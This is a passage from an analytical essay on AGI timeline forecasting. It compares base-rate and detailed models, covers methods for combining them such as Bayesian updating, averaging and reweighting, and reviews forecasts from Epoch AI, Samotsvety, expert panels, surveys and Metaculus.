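In *The Outside View isn’t magic*, Armstrong doubts Hanson's growth modes but thinks that arguments from human bias can hold across very different periods of history, because they only require people to have that particular bias. By this reasoning, the planning fallacy is a reason to suspect that an estimate for any stage of a model is too early if somebody made it by imagining the work. It gives much less reason to delay a forecast based on a measured trend, and it doesn't help anyone choose between farming, electricity and the atomic bomb as a comparison for AI.

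The planning fallacy is not a good reason to prefer base rates for AI timelines, mainly because AGI has no reference class of the kind that made base rates an effective correction elsewhere. Someone can still prefer them for other reasons, such as thinking that today's detailed forecasting models are mostly guesswork.

The planning fallacy also doesn't determine how much to correct a forecast. Suppose a model predicts AGI in five years. If that forecast is too short by the same proportion as the thesis students' estimates, the wait will be about eight years. The first schedule for the Sydney Opera House allowed six years for a job that took sixteen, and the same proportional overrun would make the wait about 13 years. Even Kahneman's textbook, which took four times as long as the typical estimate, would imply only 20 years. Davidson's central estimate gave just a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.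 Overruns of the size people cite for the planning fallacy are too small to turn the five-year forecast into Davidson's, so anyone who moves from one to the other needs a separate argument for the base rate.

In practice many people pick a round number. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo imagines a speaker who lengthens a forecast because things usually take longer than people expect: "How much? Eh, 2x longer seems good enough for now". The speaker admits that he should look for data. Doubling may well improve his forecast, and programmers have long given the same advice about schedules. But he took the factor of two from intuition, so he can't cite the track record of reference class forecasting to support it. To cite that record, he would have to collect past forecasts made in the same way, compare them with what happened, and use whatever factor resulted, even if it was less than one.

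## Combining base rates with detailed models

Forecasters can use a base rate and a detailed model together. They can start from the base rate and adjust it using the model, average the two forecasts, or treat each as a hypothesis and give more weight to the one that has predicted events better.

Suppose a base-rate model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, the figure Davidson got by counting years of unsuccessful research up to 2020. Suppose a detailed model gives a hypothetical 50%. Depending on the method, a forecaster can combine these into anything from below 10% to nearly 50%.

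### Adjusting the base rate

Davidson meant his figure to be a starting point. Bayes' theorem determines how far the forecaster should move from it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI by 2036})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no AGI by 2036})}$$

A 4% chance of AGI by 2036 is the same as odds of 1 to 24. If a forecaster who starts from those odds thinks recent AI progress is ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, her odds become 10 to 24, a probability of 29%. To get to 50%, she would have to think it 24 times as likely.

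In this method the detailed model only helps her judge the ratio. She also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If her starting point counts years, it leaves out computing power, so she can adjust for the rapid growth in computing power. If she started from Davidson's version that counts computing power, her starting point would already include that growth, and adjusting for it would count it twice.

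### Averaging

With equal weights, the average of 4% and 50% is 27%. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.96}\times\frac{0.50}{0.50}} \approx 0.20$$

This gives 17%. The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.01% is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1%, so under that rule one very confident forecaster can almost overrule the other.

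The arithmetic mean makes sense for models with incompatible assumptions, because the forecaster can weight each model's answer by the chance that its assumptions are right. The geometric mean is more common for combining forecasts from people who have each taken everything they know into account.

There is a simple mathematical case for averaging when forecasts are scored by squared error, as in the Brier score, where lower is better. If AGI arrives by 2036, the 4% forecast scores 0.92 and the 50% forecast scores 0.25, so someone who picked between them by tossing a coin would expect 0.59. The 27% average scores 0.53. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the coin-tosser expects 0.13 and the average scores 0.07. The average always does at least as well as a random choice is expected to do, though never as well as the better forecast. Averaging is therefore a good policy for someone who can't tell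 which forecast is better.

Kokotajlo objected in *Taboo “Outside View”* that forecasting research doesn't support averaging inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition. People who think it does have in mind the results of Tetlock's team, which beat the official control group by 60% in the first year of a forecasting tournament and 78% in the second, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But the team pooled forecasts from many people and gave more weight to those who had good records. Someone who puts 60% on Cotra's model and 40% on Davidson's is combining methods rather than different people's forecasts, and neither method has a record of predicting AGI.

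I think Kokotajlo is right about the research, but his objection doesn't make averaging a mistake. Someone who takes two models seriously has to weight them somehow, and stating the weights at least lets other people dispute them. But the tournament results don't show that the weights are any good.

### Reweighting by what happened

If the two models made different predictions about events since they were published, those events can help set the weights. Let $w_D$ and $w_B$ be the starting weights on the detailed model and the base-rate model, and let $L$ be how many times likelier the events were according to the detailed model. The combined probability is

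$$P = \frac{L\,w_D \times 0.50 + w_B \times 0.04}{L\,w_D + w_B}$$

With equal starting weights and $L = 10$, the detailed model gets ten elevenths of the weight, and the probability rises from 27% to about 46%. Davidson used the same method in his report to shift weight between his ways of counting trials, based on how well each fitted the fact that AGI had not been developed by 2020.

| How much likelier the events were on the detailed model | Equal starting weights | 10% on the detailed model at the start |
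|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 50% | 46% |
| 10 times | 46% | 28% |
| 2 times | 35% | 12% |
| Equally likely | 27% | 9% |
| Half as likely | 19% | 6% |

The calculation holds both forecasts fixed. The base-rate figure falls with each year that passes without AGI, reaching 2.6% by the end of 2026, but this would lower the 46% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The ratio affects the result far more, and people can easily disagree about it.

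One reason is that a base-rate model like Davidson's doesn't predict benchmark scores or time horizons, so somebody has to decide what a person who believed it would have expected. A supporter of the detailed model will suggest slow progress, which makes the ratio high. A sceptic may reply that the base rate is compatible with any pace of progress on benchmarks, so the ratio should be close to one.

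A modeller can also inflate the ratio by counting events she already knew about as evidence for her model. If she fitted her curve to time horizons up to 2025, only later ones test it. Another common mistake is treating related events as independent. Suppose AI does well on ten benchmarks, and each result is twice as likely under the detailed model. Multiplying the ten ratios gives 1,024, but if one better language model raised all ten scores, the true ratio may be little more than two.

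The ratio may also raise confidence in a part of the model that the evidence doesn't support. A detailed model usually includes the claims that AI will improve quickly on certain tests and that a high enough score means AGI is close. Fast progress on the tests supports only the first claim. Suppose a forecaster puts 50% on the base-rate model, 25% on the detailed model, and 25% on a third hypothesis, that test scores will rise quickly but AGI needs something else. Under the third hypothesis, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Her initial probability of AGI by 2036 is 17%. If the test results are ten times likelier under both fast-progress hypotheses than under the base-rate model, her probability rises to 28%, well short of 46%.

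Even so, reweighting seems the best of the three methods when models have made clear predictions in advance, because it shows exactly what people disagree about. But it needs many more such predictions than AGI forecasters have made so far.

### Epoch AI's review

A 2023 review by Epoch AI is one of the few attempts to combine both kinds of model openly. Eight staff members each estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were basically right. The review weighted each model by the average of these estimates.

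| Model | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% | 14–83% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 28% | 8–50% |
| Transitions between growth modes, based on Hanson's work | 8% | After 2100 | 16% | 4–29% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 3% | 0–7% |
| Rate of major AI insights since 1945 | 8% | After 3000 | 3% | 0–15% |
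| Weighted average | 27% | 2089 | | |

The organisation's staff disagreed a great deal about how to weight the same five models. Applying one person's weights to the figures for 2050 gives about 16%, and applying another's gives 41%.

Epoch AI found that its averaging method mattered even more than the weights. It used the ordinary average of the probabilities, so the chance in some models that AGI is centuries away pushed the combined median out to 2089. If it had taken the weighted median of the five models' medians instead, the result would have been between 2052 and 2064, because biological anchors alone had half the weight. The two methods differ by at least 25 years, and neither is obviously wrong.

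Some models gave probabilities for only a few dates, so Epoch AI also filled the gaps by fitting a smooth curve to each model, then averaged the curves. One odd effect is that the combined chance by 2030 is 8%, which equals the highest of the five models' own figures, although any average of those figures would be lower.

The review separately combined five forecasts from people and groups, using the geometric mean of the odds, and got a median of 2045. Epoch AI thought these forecasters probably relied mostly on recent progress in machine learning rather than on base rates. Merging the two results without double counting would be hard, because people who forecast by judgment have often read the models, and Cotra appears in both lists.

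An amateur forecaster who spent about 40 hours on a timeline for transformative AI, and published every weight, ran into the same problem. The final forecast put 20% on an inside view and 80% on an "outside view". But half of that outside view came from two versions of Davidson's method, a fifth from Cotra's model, and the rest from a survey and other people's forecasts. So the 80% doesn't measure how much the forecaster relied on base rates. Davidson's method had 40% of the total weight, and the inside view also used a version of Cotra's model. The forecast gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the forecaster warned that this depended heavily on which forecasts went into the outside view.

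### Samotsvety's change of method

The forecasting group Samotsvety raised its probabilities for AGI within a few months. In September 2022, it published a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023, eight of its members gave average chances of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The group described the older figures as "a bit lower", but it now gave AGI about the same chance by 2030 as it had previously given by late 2042.

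Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test. Judges would try hard to tell it apart from people who could answer questions better than 95% of the population and could also consult experts.

The group gave several reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time on the arguments and on using the latest AI systems. Some still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule, but overall the group had moved toward "more direct considerations", such as how AI would progress year by year and whether a war over Taiwan would interrupt it. The group didn't report how much each reason contributed, so we can't say how much the change of method alone moved the forecast. Epoch AI thought the change of method was a large factor.

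The medians of Samotsvety's members ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group has an excellent track record, but it pointed out that most of that record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. The record is a reason to take the group seriously, but it doesn't show whether moving away from base rates improved its forecasts.

### The latest dates

The table gives recent forecasts from larger groups, along with one individual's.

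| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
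| Superforecasters, same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and several other tests | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The AI Futures forecasts are earlier than all of these.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The panel's dates, including the median of 2050, assume that this happens. If we multiply that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

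The dates in AI Impacts' surveys have moved earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) reported that the 2023 survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2042 date comes from the next survey, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect later progress in AI. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

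In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. Nearly a year later, the median had shifted only three months further into the future.

### Definition, wording and method

The effect of the definition is clearest when similar people forecast different targets. Metaculus users also forecast a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests. In July 2026 their median for it was August 2028, four years earlier than for the harder target. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey by the outlet Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already existed. Their definition was looser, requiring a well-trained person's ability at a wide range of intellectual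 tasks rather than at every task. The survey was small, so a different sample might give a quite different percentage.

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to explain by differences in definition. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Sarma and colleagues estimate that changing the wording but not the definition can shift a survey's dates by 10 to 15 years.

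Judging by the definitions alone, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts should also have given an earlier date than the AI Impacts researchers, but their median is eight years later. The institute's version of AGI sounds much easier to achieve than AI that does everything better and more cheaply than people, because it leaves out physical work, has to beat people at only 90% of the tasks in each job, and can cost up to five times as much as a person. The difference must come from who answered, how they reasoned or how the questions were framed.

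Some gaps between published dates come from how people summarize a forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same criteria as the Metaculus question, showed an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. An expected year is a mean, and a small chance of very late dates pulls a mean later than the median. For example, if two groups both think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2050, one could publish the median, 2032, and the other the mean, 2037.

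### How far base rates drive these dates

The expert panel can be giving only limited weight to base rates like Davidson's. His central estimate gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, and the median expert gives 80%. Even if the rest of an expert's forecast made AGI certain by 2100, Davidson's figure could have at most 25% of the weight in an average that reached 80%. The definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

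The experts don't seem to be simply extending recent trends either. They predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and gave 2030 as the median date for eight hours. That is only one and a quarter doublings in three years or more, much slower than recent growth. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. The experts may have expected obstacles to slow progress, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

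In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of forecasters' written reasons from the panel's early surveys. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. People who gave high forecasts on this question mostly didn't discuss base rates, or argued that AI changes the situation too much for past rates to apply. This is consistent with Samotsvety's forecasts, which moved earlier as base rates lost influence. This pattern doesn't show whether ignoring base rates led people to early dates, or whether people who already expected early dates saw no use for base rates.

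Forecasters can also give the same date for opposite reasons. In a later survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some members saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies much more revenue. So an expert panel's median can match a base rate even if the experts didn't use one.

People who explain their forecasts at length mostly start from trends. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days. At that rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. The author doubts the trend will hold that long, because growth in computing power will probably slow and AI may start to speed up its own development.

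In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander starts from the same kind of trend. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. He reserves part of the remaining 25% for what he calls the outside view, which he explains by saying that some smart people, including Narayanan and Kapoor's team, think a very late date is possible. By the definitions used here, that is deference rather than a base rate.

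He does use a past case to forecast a later stage, the adoption of AI. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Because AI has spread faster so far, he expects about ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. One past technology is an analogy rather than a reference class, but it at least gives him a precedent to adjust.
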